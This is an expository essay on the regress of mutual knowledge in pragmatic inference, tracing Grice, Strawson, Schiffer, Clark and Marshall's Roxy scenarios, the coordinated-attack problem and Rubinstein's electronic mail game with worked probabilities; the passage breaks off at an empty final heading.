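# The regress problem in pragmatic inference: how people and machines work out what was left unsaid

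## What speakers leave unsaid and how listeners recover it

Pragmatic inference is the reasoning a listener uses to work out what a speaker meant from the words the speaker said. The words and the meaning often differ, because speakers leave out a great deal and rely on listeners to supply it. Philosophers and linguists have trouble describing this reasoning because the listener seems to need beliefs about the speaker's beliefs, some of which are about the listener's own beliefs, and it is hard to say at which level the nesting could stop. This regress problem matters to anyone who wants to explain how conversation works and to people who build machines that take instructions in ordinary language.

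Suppose a manager asks her assistant whether the reports are ready, and he answers that some of them are. She concludes that some are not, although he has not said so and his answer would still be true if all of them were ready. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. The listener hears a weaker word, "some", and infers that a stronger one, "all", does not apply.

An hour later she asks him to print the budget report for the meeting. There are three drafts, and she doesn't say which one she wants or how many copies. He prints the latest draft, with one copy for each person attending. If he had brought her a single copy, she would have been annoyed, and he could fairly have replied that she never gave a number. Her request is an underspecified instruction, which is one that leaves open a choice that matters to the person who gave it.

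### Saying and implicating

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but suggests something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who yields to temptation. Grice introduced the verb "implicate" for suggesting something in this way, "implicature" for the act and "implicatum" for the thing suggested. Later writers usually call the thing suggested an implicature too. What a speaker says, in Grice's sense, is close to the conventional meaning of the words, once the listener has settled whom "he" refers to, what time the speaker is talking about and which sense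 an ambiguous word has.

John Stuart Mill described this kind of inference before the term "implicature" existed. Kent Bach's *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes his example of a man who says he saw some of your children today. Mill wrote that you may infer the man did not see them all, because if he had, he would probably have said so. He added that the inference is good only if the man must have known whether the children he saw were all of them.

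Grice added an account of how such inferences work. He thought that conversation is usually a joint effort with a purpose both parties accept. Under his Cooperative Principle, each should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He divided the more specific maxims into four groups. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant. Under Manner, they should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. Grice found the same expectations outside language. If I need four screws while we mend a car, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing a cake, I don't expect you to hand me a good book. He hoped to show that following the maxims is rational and not merely habitual, but admitted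 he was not sure this could be done.

This explains the manager's inference about the reports. If the assistant had known that all the reports were ready, he could have said "all", which is more informative than "some", just as short and just as relevant. So he either believes that some are not ready or does not know whether they all are. In Grice's example of the second case, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". A more exact answer would have broken the maxim about evidence, so the speaker implicates that he does not know the town. Mill's proviso decides between the two readings. Because the assistant looks after the reports, the manager assumes he knows whether they are all ready, and so infers that some are not. The assistant could still cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them", without taking back anything he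 said.

The printing request fits Grice's maxims less neatly, because he stated them as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information. He noted that the scheme would have to widen to cover directing what other people do. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) had already remarked that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. The listener chooses the reading that suits the speaker's obvious purpose. But not everything a listener fills in is an implicature. The manager may never have thought about the number of copies. In that case she meant nothing in particular about it, and the assistant has to work out what she would want rather than recover a hidden message.

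### What it is to mean something

An implicature is something a speaker means, so the account of implicature depends on an account of meaning, which Grice had supplied in the earlier article. He begins with the simplest proposal, that to mean something is to intend to produce a belief in an audience, and gives a counterexample. Suppose I leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think B did it. I intend to produce a belief, but I don't mean anything by the handkerchief. To mean something by it, it seems I must also intend the detective to recognise my intention.

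Meaning something takes more than intending an audience to believe it and to recognize that intention. In Grice's example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends it. The head would have convinced her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions. Grice also compares a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife and another man behaving too familiarly, the photograph persuades him by itself. If I draw the scene, he will believe me only if he takes me to be telling him something and not just doodling. Grice therefore counts only the drawing as a case of meaning.

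The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out the resulting definition in three clauses. A speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, she intends:

A speaker who means that *p* intends the utterance to lead the audience to believe that *p*. The speaker also intends the audience to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be their reason for believing that *p*.

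For requests, the intended effect is an action rather than a belief. The definition has well-known problems. For example, a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 surely means it, even though the examiner already believed it. Bach, following John Searle and Peter Strawson, fixes this by requiring only that the speaker intend the audience to understand her, whether or not they believe or obey.

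Grice's shorter formulation bears directly on the regress. In it, the speaker intends to produce a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention", so the intention refers to itself. Grice conceded that this looks paradoxical but denied that it is. Bach agrees and insists that this is a single intention that refers to itself, not a series of intentions. To understand the speaker, the listener need not already know what she intends; it is enough to presume that she, like any speaker, intends to communicate something. Strawson, Stephen Schiffer and later Grice himself replaced the self-reference with a stack of separate intentions, each an intention that the audience should recognise the one below it. The stack grew whenever somebody found a new counterexample.

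### How a listener works out an implicature

In the 1975 article, Grice gives a general pattern for deriving an implicature. The manager would apply it to the reports as follows.

1. He has said that some of the reports are ready.
2. I have no reason to think that he is disregarding the maxims, or at any rate the Cooperative Principle.
3. He could not be observing them unless he thought that some of the reports are not ready.
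4. He knows, and knows that I know that he knows, that I can see that I have to suppose he thinks this.
5. He has done nothing to stop me from thinking that some are not ready.
6. He intends me to think so, or is at least willing to let me.
7. So he has implicated that some of the reports are not ready.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. If the manager learned that the assistant had looked at only half the pile, the manager would have a better explanation of "some" than the one in step 3.

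Step 4 introduces nested attitudes. In full, it requires that the assistant knows that the manager knows that he knows that she can see that he must think some reports are unfinished. Even a simple remark like this involves five attitudes, alternating between his and hers.

Requirements like step 4 serve a purpose. Suppose the assistant believed that the manager only wanted a report to read on the train. "Some are ready" would then be a complete answer. She might still guess from it that the others were unfinished, but he would not have meant to tell her so. Step 4 excludes this case because it requires him to know what she can work out. The further layers exclude subtler mismatches. For instance, she might not realise that he knows what she can work out, and so put the suggestion down to carelessness. But nothing in the pattern justifies stopping where it does.

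Grice was not consistent about the number of layers. When he works through the remark about prison, the corresponding step is only that the speaker knows the listener can work out what is implied. His formal definition of implicature has an intermediate version, in which the speaker thinks, and would expect the hearer to think that he thinks, that the hearer can do so. The encyclopedia's restatement of the pattern omits the extra layers, and the inference still reads well without them. Grice does, however, include a shared element in his list of the data a listener relies on. Besides the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, he lists the fact that all of this is available to both parties and that both know or assume that it is.

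Grice required that a listener be *able* to work an implicature out, but allowed that she might grasp it intuitively, so he is not committed to the view that listeners run through the seven steps in their heads. Bach complains that many critics have overlooked this and read the steps as a psychological model. On Bach's reading, step 4 is part of a justification the listener could give, and what she actually does before she understands remains an open question.

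### Shared belief, mutual belief and common ground

The phrase "both parties know" needs to be replaced with more precise terms. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on common ground, Ken and Maggy are in London and agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Let *p* be the proposition that they will meet there at noon.

Ken and Maggy have a shared belief of order 1 if both of them believe *p*. Suppose *p* is that both will be at the museum. A friend might have told each of them separately that the other would be there, so that both believe *p* but each thinks the other doesn't. They have a shared belief of order 2 if both believe that both believe *p*. In general, they have a shared belief of order *n* + 1 if both believe that they have a shared belief of order *n*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024)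 defines these levels in the same way.

Mutual belief is shared belief of every order. Some authors prefer a bounded version. Bach and Robert Harnish, for example, stop at order 3 in their 1979 book. Mutual knowledge has the same structure with "know" in place of "believe". It is more demanding because nobody can know what is false. Economists and logicians call the unlimited series "common knowledge". However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses "mutual knowledge" for order 1 alone, where each person knows the fact but may know nothing about what the others know.

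Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared. For Ken and Maggy it includes the appointment, the English language and a good deal about London. Theorists disagree about what it is made of. Some say it consists of beliefs or similar states of mind. Others, following the philosopher David Lewis, say it consists of reasons to believe. Once Ken and Maggy have made the agreement aloud, they have reason to believe *p* at every order, even if neither ever forms a belief beyond the second or third. Still others say it consists of commitments. If Maggy fails to appear, Ken has a complaint against her that he would not have if he had merely expected her to come.

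### Three regresses

"The regress" can mean several things, and writers do not always distinguish them. The names below are meant to organize the debate and are not established terms.

The *regress of conditions* is the claim that communication succeeds only if infinitely many levels of belief or intention hold. The best-known arguments for it are stories in which two people share a belief up to some level and still misunderstand each other, such as the film-festival scenarios of the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall.

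The *regress of checking* is the claim that speakers or listeners would have to verify the levels one after another. By the count in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four orders of Ken and Maggy's belief expand into 2, 4, 8 and 16 propositions, 30 in all, and for a party of ten the total passes 11,000. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, the founders of relevance theory, objected to mutual knowledge because establishing it would take "an infinite series of checks", which no conversation leaves time for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground replies that the objection assumes people verify each level separately, whereas a single short formula can represent the whole series. If this reply works, it removes the need for endless checking, but the infinitely many conditions remain. The same entry asks whether anyone could actually have infinitely many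 distinct beliefs, and finds that the answer depends on what beliefs are. Conversely, showing that three orders are enough would make the conditions finite, but a listener who had to check those orders would still have 14 propositions to get through in about a second.

The *regress of prediction* concerns choice. The economist Thomas Schelling described a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, but that depends on where the other expects the first to go, and so on. Speakers and listeners are in a similar position. The assistant chooses "some" by predicting how the manager will interpret it, and she interprets it by predicting which word he would have chosen if all the reports had been ready, so each prediction depends on the other. Layered models of conversation give these predictions a starting point, an imaginary listener who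 takes words literally. Such a model can predict people's choices well without settling whether communication requires mutual belief. Mutual belief about the situation would not settle the prediction either. Schelling's couple could have mutual knowledge of the floor plan, their wish to meet and each other's good sense, and still not know which floor to try. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge, they find each other because both love cappuccino and each expects the other to be at the coffee bar.

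## How the regress of mutual knowledge arises

The regress of conditions arose from attempts to repair Grice's definition of meaning. Grice required a speaker to intend that an audience believe something, that they recognise this intention, and that they treat the recognition as a reason for the belief. Strawson's *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) described a man who has all these intentions but isn't telling anyone anything.

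### Hidden intentions

A concrete version of Strawson's abstract case might go like this. Sam wants Alice to believe that the roof leaks, which it does. He pours water on the attic floor, where she is bound to find it. Alice is watching him from the stairs. Sam knows this, but she doesn't know that he knows. She knows the puddle is fake, so it isn't evidence that the roof leaks. But she can also see that Sam wants her to believe the roof leaks, and she trusts him not to want that unless it were true. So she concludes that the roof leaks, for the reason Sam intended.

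Sam meets all of Grice's requirements, yet he hasn't told Alice that the roof leaks. As far as she can see, he was trying to trick her into a true belief and she caught him. Strawson argues that a speaker who communicates must at least try to make the audience think he is letting them know something, and Sam has made sure that Alice won't think that.

Strawson therefore adds a fourth intention: the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that he intends them to recognise what he wants them to believe. This excludes Sam, who wants Alice to think he doesn't know she can see what he is doing. Strawson claims only that this fourth intention is necessary, and allows that more might be needed. He also sees that the nesting extends to the listener, who must take the speaker to have all four intentions in order to understand him.

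People sometimes do this out of tact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Dennis Stampe's example of a man who plays bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win and to know that he wants it. An open signal would offend the boss, so when the man has a good hand, he gives a smile that looks almost spontaneous. He expects the boss to notice that the smile is fake, to reason that a bluff would be out of place at bridge, and to conclude that the man has a good hand and hoped the smile would pass as involuntary. The boss then knows about the hand, but as far as he can tell, the man has not signalled to him.

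Strawson's extra intention also deals with the bridge player. But in his 1972 book *Meaning*, the philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued that a fifth intention was needed. Extending the attic story shows why. Suppose Sam glances at Alice's reflection in the window and makes sure she notices, but behaves as if he thinks she missed it. Alice now realises that Sam knows she is watching, and that he therefore expects her to see through the puddle and work out what he wants her to believe. This meets Strawson's requirement. But Sam is still hiding something, because Alice thinks he wants her to feel unobserved. To exclude this version, the definition must also require Sam to intend her to recognise the fourth intention.

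Schiffer saw that this could go on for ever. Any finite list of intentions has a last member, and the definition doesn't require the speaker to want the audience to recognise that one. The speaker can therefore keep that intention secret, and a secret of this kind stopped Sam from telling Alice anything. A new clause can rule out the secret, but it adds another intention that the speaker can hide, so somebody can build a new counterexample around that intention.

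Schiffer's solution was to add mutual knowledge to the definition. The speaker must intend to make it mutually known between her and her audience that she is trying to produce a certain effect by getting them to recognise her intention. The bridge player fails this test because his boss doesn't know that he was supposed to see through the smile. David Lewis had introduced a very similar notion in 1969 to explain conventions. *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Geurts, 2024) quotes an even older example, an early twentieth-century manuscript in which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considers what two people take for granted when they meet in person. Peirce writes that he would know these things, know that the other knew them, and so on "ad infinitum and vice versa". Schiffer went further by arguing that a speaker cannot mean anything without aiming at such knowledge.

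Grice worried that Schiffer had replaced an endless series of intentions with an endless series of pieces of knowledge. Schiffer called the second series a "harmless regress" because it also arises for one person alone. Someone who knows that Berlin is in Germany presumably knows that she knows it, knows that she knows that, and so on, and nobody considers this a problem. The comparison gives Schiffer only limited support, because philosophers dispute whether people always know that they know something. Also, when two people are involved, each new level concerns somebody else's mind, so one of them may lack the evidence for it, as Alice did on the stairs. Grice preferred to forbid hidden intentions.

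### Ann, Bob and the film at the Roxy

Schiffer's argument concerns what it is to mean something. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall turned it into a question about what speakers do in the few seconds before they choose a phrase. The paper is about definite reference, in which a speaker uses a phrase such as "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" to pick out a particular thing for the listener to identify.

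The Roxy is holding a Marx brothers festival, with one film each night for a week. In every version of the story, Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*, which is the film that is actually on. Clark and Marshall ask what would give her good reason to believe that Bob won't think of the wrong film or have to ask which one she means. They arrive at a growing list of conditions:

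1. Ann knows that the film is *Monkey Business*.
2. Ann knows that Bob knows this.
3. Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows this.
4. Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows this.
5. Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows this.

The conditions need to hold only once Ann has spoken. She can ask Bob to pass the salt even if he hasn't noticed it, because her request makes him look for it.

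In Version 1, Ann reads the early edition of Wednesday's newspaper, which lists *Monkey Business*, so Condition 1 holds. But the story leaves out what Bob has read, and Ann can't be sure that he knows which film is on.

The other versions all start with Ann and Bob reading the early edition together. This time it lists *A Day at the Races*, and the late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. The versions differ in who sees the correction and who knows that the other has seen it.

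In Version 2, Ann sees the late edition after Bob has left. She knows which film is on, so condition 1 holds, but condition 2 fails because she has no reason to think that Bob knows. He will most likely think she is asking about *A Day at the Races*.

In Version 3, Bob sees the late edition and circles the correction in red. Ann later picks up the same copy and recognises his circle, but realises he can't know she has seen it. Conditions 1 and 2 hold, since both know which film is on and Ann knows that Bob does. Condition 3 fails because Bob thinks Ann still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he is likely to think she means that film.

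In Version 4, Ann sees the late edition first and marks the correction with a blue pencil. Bob then picks up the paper and sees her mark, without noticing that Ann is watching him. Conditions 1 to 3 hold, because she has seen him find out that she knows. Condition 4 fails, because Bob doesn't know that she saw him reading the correction. He thinks that she thinks he still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he may suppose she is using the phrase to make him think of that film.

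In Version 5, Bob circles the correction in red, and Ann later notices both the correction and his circle. Bob sees her notice them. Ann sees in a mirror that he is watching, but he doesn't see that she has noticed him. Conditions 1 to 4 hold, because she has seen him find out that she knows he knows. Condition 5 fails because Bob believes that Ann thinks he doesn't know she has read the correction. So he may again suppose that she expects him to think of *A Day at the Races*.

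Clark and Marshall also give a method for producing the next version. Each condition on Ann has a counterpart for Bob. Write A(*n*) for Ann's condition at level *n* and B(*n*) for Bob's:

- A(1): Ann knows that the film is *Monkey Business*.
- B(1): Bob knows that the film is *Monkey Business*.
- A(*n* + 1): Ann knows that B(*n*) holds.
- B(*n* + 1): Bob knows that A(*n*) holds.

A story in which A(1) to A(*n*) all hold but Ann can't be sure of B(*n*) shows that the first *n* conditions are not enough. Requiring her to know B(*n*) fixes this, but that requirement is A(*n* + 1), and a new story can show that the first *n* + 1 conditions are not enough either. Each new story gives Bob one more discovery, which Ann sees him make without his noticing. A sixth version could begin like the fourth, with Bob reading the pencil mark while Ann watches. This time he catches her watching, and she realises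 that he has, but he doesn't know that she realises it. Conditions 1 to 5 then hold, but condition 6 fails.

This method would defeat any finite list of conditions, and some writers had proposed such lists. Clark and Marshall report that Kempson's 1975 account of shared knowledge listed only the first four conditions. Robert Stalnaker also began with a short list, but in 1978 he replaced it with common ground, which he explained as common or mutual knowledge.

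The scenarios become less convincing as they become more complicated, however. In Versions 2 and 3, Clark and Marshall say that Bob is likely to think of the wrong film. In Version 4, they say only that Ann is not completely justified in expecting him to think of the right one. By then Bob knows that *Monkey Business* is on and that Ann knows it too. To go wrong, he would have to suppose that she was describing *A Day at the Races* as tonight's film while knowing that it wasn't, which is possible but would be odd of her. The method therefore shows that no finite list guarantees success, but not that a gap at the fifth or sixth level would often cause a misunderstanding.

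### The mutual knowledge paradox

If Ann has to make sure of every condition, she should never get as far as asking her question. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox and trace it to four assumptions:

- Ann ordinarily tries to make references that succeed, so that Bob neither thinks of the wrong thing nor has to ask which one she means.
- To make such a reference, she must assure herself of each of the infinitely many conditions.
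- Each condition takes some time or mental capacity to check, however little.
- She ordinarily makes a reference within a few seconds.

The argument also assumes that people can't make all the checks in parallel, a condition Clark and Marshall state in *Reference Diaries*, an earlier version of the work. They apply the paradox there to interpreting a reference as well as making one, so Bob has the same problem as Ann. Strictly, each check must also take some minimum time, because infinitely many checks would fit into two seconds if the first took one second and each later one took half as long as the one before. But nobody expects the deeper levels to be easier to check than the shallow ones.

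Clark and Marshall see little prospect of giving up the assumptions about how long each check takes or how fast people speak. That leaves two they might give up, that Ann aims at success and that success requires her to check everything.

A more compact definition doesn't by itself help Ann. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had suggested that two people mutually know *p* when both know *p* and also know this very fact about themselves. Clark and Marshall compare this to two people looking at a photograph next to a second picture, which shows them looking at both pictures. Ann still has to find out whether the definition applies to her and Bob, and if she does that by working through its parts, she meets the same series again. This limits the reply that a single formula can represent every level, because the formula would save Ann time only if she also had a quick way of telling that it was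 true.

Clark and Marshall first consider relaxing the assumption that Ann aims at success. Speakers sometimes guess at what their listeners know, and often get away with it. When a guess fails, the listener looks puzzled or asks a question, and the speaker tries again. These repairs are common in spontaneous speech. But Clark and Marshall think people want to avoid misunderstandings where they can, so there should be some method that gets them close to success without an infinite search.

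### Checking only a few levels

The simplest method is to stop partway down the list of conditions. Clark and Marshall call such procedures truncation heuristics. Ann might check conditions 1 to 4 in order, or check only condition 4. Either way, the more certain she wants to be, the further down the list she goes.

Going straight to condition 4 is less risky than it seems, because conditions 1 to 3 follow from it, provided that Ann and Bob draw the obvious consequences of what they know. Nobody can know something false, so if Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows that he knows which film is on, then he does know it. The same inference fails for belief, since Ann can believe that Bob believes something without believing it herself.

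Neither procedure directly covers condition 5 or the conditions above it. Clark and Marshall defend this gap on what they call "actuarial grounds", meaning that the higher conditions are very likely to hold whenever condition 4 does. Condition 4 is true and condition 5 false only in unusual cases, such as when someone secretly glances in a mirror, and most people who know this much about each other have learned it openly. Mistakes should therefore be rare and confined to complicated situations. This is plausible, but Clark and Marshall don't count how often a higher condition fails when condition 4 holds.

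A speaker can sometimes make up for a missing level by her choice of words. In Version 4a, the early edition announces a double feature of *Monkey Business* and *A Day at the Races*. Ann sees in the late edition that the cinema has cancelled *A Day at the Races*, and marks the notice. Bob later sees her mark while she watches unnoticed. Condition 4 fails, just as in Version 4, because Bob thinks that Ann thinks he still expects two films. But she then asks about "the movie", in the singular. The phrase doesn't fit two films, so Bob can infer that she knows he has heard about the cancellation. Ann can foresee this inference, he can work out that she foresaw it, and the remaining levels follow.

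Bob can't always work out which film Ann means from her use of the singular. If Ann didn't know whether Bob had heard about the cancellation, he might realise from her question that she had one film in mind, but he couldn't tell which.

Clark and Marshall asked people what the speaker was referring to in scenarios like Version 4a. They report, without giving figures, that their subjects seemed to reason in roughly this way and had more trouble as the scenarios became more complicated. The result suggests that people can use truncation to solve a puzzle they are given, which is weak evidence that they use it when they talk.

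Clark and Marshall doubt that they do, partly because nested statements are hard to grasp. Their example comes from the Watergate scandal. Readers can fairly easily follow a sentence in which John Dean knew that Nixon knew that Haldeman knew that Magruder knew about the burglary, because the knowledge passes along a line of people. They have much more trouble with one in which Dean knew that Nixon knew that Dean knew that Nixon knew about it. The two sentences have the same grammar, so Clark and Marshall attribute the difficulty to the way the knowledge turns back on itself.

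Clark and Marshall also cite studies of children. In 1970, Miller and colleagues asked children to describe cartoons of people thinking about people thinking. No more than half of the twelve-year-olds could handle a reciprocal relation like the one in condition 2, and fewer than a third could handle one like condition 3. Yet children of six to eight seem to use definite reference successfully much of the time. They shouldn't be able to if they had to check condition 4 first. Clark and Marshall admit that this is far from conclusive, because the studies required children to talk explicitly about thoughts. A child who can't describe a nested thought may still be sensitive to what a listener knows.

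Their other objection applies however difficult the levels are. Ann doesn't store statements about what Bob knows she knows for everything she might mention, so to check condition 3 she has to infer it from evidence. The best evidence would be that she and Bob had looked at the correction together, but that supports condition 4 and every later condition equally well. Instead of going through even a short list of conditions, she would do better to check that they really did look at the correction together.

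This is the stronger objection, though it applies only when such evidence is available. In Version 4, Ann's evidence comes in separate pieces, from the newspaper, the pencil mark and her own spying, and each piece establishes only some of the conditions. Clark and Marshall accept that people may use truncation in cases like that. For ordinary conversation, they propose that speakers look for copresence, an occasion on which speaker, listener and object were openly present together. Ann can then still aim at success without checking each condition separately.

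### From reference to implicature

Ann has to get Bob to think of the right film. An implicature is a whole proposition rather than a thing to be picked out, so showing that the same regress arises for implicatures requires a further argument.

The theory of meaning offers one way to connect implicature with mutual knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the idea of conversational implicature needs that theory for its full development. If Schiffer is right that meaning something involves mutual knowledge, then so does implicating it. This argument depends on Schiffer's definition, and it doesn't cover everything Grice was prepared to call an implicature, because he allowed that the speaker might merely be willing to let the listener draw the conclusion. Such a speaker needn't have the intentions on which Strawson and Schiffer built their counterexamples.

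Another way is to construct scenarios like those at the Roxy for implicature itself. Clark and Marshall's account covers only direct definite references. A waiter who says that "the ham sandwich" is sitting at table six refers indirectly to the customer who ordered it. Clark and Marshall compare his remark to asking whether someone knows the time in order to be told the time. Bob could identify the sandwich and still misunderstand the waiter if he didn't connect it to the customer. Clark and Marshall leave this case, the one most like implicature, to other theories.

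When the assistant says that some of the reports are ready, the manager's inference that the others are not depends on her believing that he has checked the whole pile. Suppose he has checked it all and knows that several reports are unfinished, but would rather not admit it. He thinks she believes he has seen only half. In fact she has come across his completed checklist, and he doesn't know that. She therefore concludes that some reports are unfinished. Unlike the mismatches in the Roxy example, which threatened to make Bob think of the wrong film, this one leads the manager to a true conclusion, but one the assistant didn't mean to convey.

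A regress for implicature requires a stricter standard of success, under which the listener must recognise that the speaker meant the conclusion, not merely arrive at it. One also needs to specify which facts the two people must mutually know. In the Roxy example, the only such fact is which film is on. In the reports example, the candidates include what the manager wants to know, how much of the pile the assistant has checked, and the fact that he could have said "all". Grice's list of what a listener relies on included a shared element of this kind, but not an endless series. The implicated proposition itself can't be mutually known in advance, since it may be news to the listener.

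The assumptions about speed and success would also need their own support. People refer to things within seconds, but it takes experiments to find out whether they draw implicatures as quickly. Speakers also have fewer chances to repair a failed implicature than a failed reference. If Bob can't tell which film Ann means, he looks puzzled and she can explain. But if the manager wrongly concludes that some of the reports are unfinished, nothing seems odd to her, so the assistant may never learn that she misunderstood him.

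## Whether a finite number of levels can be enough

The Roxy story suggests that communication needs only the first few levels of shared knowledge, because by the sixth version a misunderstanding between Ann and Bob had become hard to imagine. Two problems from computer science and economics seem to refute this. In both, people who share knowledge to any finite order, however high, should refuse to act together, although they could do so if the knowledge were mutual.

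### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists call the older problem coordinated attack. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat. Their generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp, and he may not get through.

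Suppose the northern general sends word to the southern general that he will attack at dawn. He doesn't know whether the message has arrived, so she sends a confirmation. She doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, so he confirms that too. Every delivery adds a level of knowledge, but whoever sent the last message still doesn't know whether it arrived.

To see why this stops them, assume that a general attacks only if he believes the other will, and that a general who attacks believes he is doing so. If both attack, each believes that both are attacking. If each also believes that the other follows these rules, each believes that the other believes that both are attacking. If they mutually believe in the rules, the same argument applies at every order, so generals who both attack must mutually believe that both are attacking. No number of messages can give them that belief, so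 neither attacks.

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), the philosopher Harvey Lederman calls this a paradox because attacking after a few messages seems sensible. He imagines the generals telling their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack".

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game*, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989), gave a closely related problem exact probabilities and payoffs. The version here is the slightly simpler one Lederman uses, with the story changed.

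Rita and Carl must each decide whether to join a project. A fair coin settles whether the project is good or bad. Each player's payoff is as follows:

| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a good project | 1 | −2 |
| Joining a bad project | −2 | −2 |
| Staying out of either | 0 | 0 |

Only Rita sees the coin. If the project is good, her computer automatically emails Carl's. Each computer automatically replies to any message it receives, so the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each message has the same probability *e* of being lost. At the end, each player sees only how many messages their own computer sent.

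With *e* = 0.1, the players can reason like this:

1. If Rita's computer has sent no messages, she knows the project is bad and stays out.
2. If Carl's computer has sent no messages, either the project is bad, which had a probability of 1/2, or it is good and Rita's first message failed, which had a probability of *e*/2. The probability that it is bad is therefore 1/(1 + *e*), or 10/11. Joining would yield at most 1/11 × 1 − 10/11 × 2 = −19/11, so he stays out.
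3. If Rita's computer has sent one message, she got no answer. Either her message failed (probability *e*/2) or it arrived and Carl's reply failed (probability *e*(1 − *e*)/2). She gives the first possibility a probability of 1/(2 − *e*) = 10/19, or about 0.53. In that case Carl has sent nothing and, by step 2, stays out. Even if he were certain to join in the other case, joining would yield only 9/19 × 1 − 10/19 × 2 = −11/19, or about −0.58. So she stays out.
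4. If Carl's computer has sent one message, either that message failed or Rita's next one did. The probabilities are the same as in step 3, and Rita stays out if his message failed. So he stays out too.

The same argument applies after two messages, three messages and so on. Neither player ever joins.

The argument works because an unanswered player always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message failed, since the other player's reply could fail only if that message had already got through. A more reliable network doesn't help. With *e* = 0.001, the computers send about a thousand messages on average when the project is good, which gives Rita and Carl hundreds of orders of shared knowledge. But each still thinks it just over 50% likely that their last message failed, and joining still yields at most about −0.5. If they had stood together and watched the coin land,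 each could have joined, expecting the other to do the same.

### Doubts about the other player

Lederman points out that people playing games much like this one for the first time often act after only a few messages. He thinks a theory that implies they are irrational is mistaken, and he looks for the mistake in its assumptions about the players' beliefs.

Each step of the induction needs a further assumption of this kind. In step 3, Rita has to be sure that Carl is rational. In step 4, Carl has to be sure that Rita is rational and that she is sure he is rational. To cover every number of messages, the players need mutual certainty that they are both rational.

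A simplified form of Lederman's model shows what can happen when the players lack common knowledge that they are rational. Suppose Carl thinks Rita may be rash, meaning that she joins after sending one message even though she should expect to lose by it. A cautious Rita waits until she has sent two. If Carl has sent one message and thinks Rita is rash with probability 0.6, his expected payoff from joining is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−11/19) = 7/19, or about 0.37, so he joins. A cautious Rita who has sent two messages knows that Carl has sent at least one, so she joins as well. This can happen even if both players are entirely rational, because Carl only needs to doubt that Rita is. Lederman shows that the doubt can also occur at any deeper level of the players' beliefs about each other, in which case they need more messages before they act.

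Coordination therefore requires mutual knowledge only if we have already assumed a great deal of mutual knowledge about the players. Lederman compares this assumption to treating objects as points in classical physics, which simplifies the calculations but doesn't show that bridges have no length. He doesn't claim to have proved that doubts about rationality explain what people do in experiments. People may instead not reason through many steps, and 0.6 is a high probability to assign to a colleague acting rashly.

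### One level for certain and the rest probable

Another reply is to keep the players rational but define *almost* mutual knowledge differently. Rubinstein's players are certain of many levels, then think the next is less likely than not to hold. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed an approximation in which people are nearly certain at every level.

Someone *p*-believes a proposition if she gives it a probability of at least *p*. Roughly, two people have common *p*-belief in it if both *p*-believe it, both *p*-believe that both do, and so on without end. According to *Beyond unison*, an article on how musicians coordinate, people can behave almost as they would with mutual knowledge when *p* is close to 1.

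To compare the two approximations, suppose that a mediator, rather than Rita, watches the coin. If the project is good, the mediator sends one message to each player, with no replies, and each message independently has a 5% chance of failing. A player who receives a message knows that the project is good. She doesn't know that the other player knows, but she gives it a probability of 0.95. So when both messages arrive, each player gives a probability of 0.95 to both having arrived, and the players have common 0.95-belief that the project is good. If each player joins on receiving a message, a player who receives one has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85.

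With these payoffs, joining is worthwhile when the other player is at least two-thirds likely to join. The mediator's messages easily meet that threshold. In the electronic mail game with *e* = 0.1, common *p*-belief that the project is good never rises above 9/19, or about 0.47, however long the exchange. So the mediator's players can act together even though they know only the first level for certain, while the email players can't, even with hundreds of levels. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result for a game with a mediator, if messages fail rarely enough.

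This supports the hope that a finite amount of *knowledge* is enough. It helps less with the regress of conditions, because common *p*-belief still has infinitely many levels and only lowers the confidence needed at each. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman argues that people never have even an approximation of common knowledge, including when they look at an object together or have just discussed something. The logician Richmond Thomason objects that Lederman's arguments concern practical decisions rather than the common ground of a conversation.

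### Why talk is more forgiving

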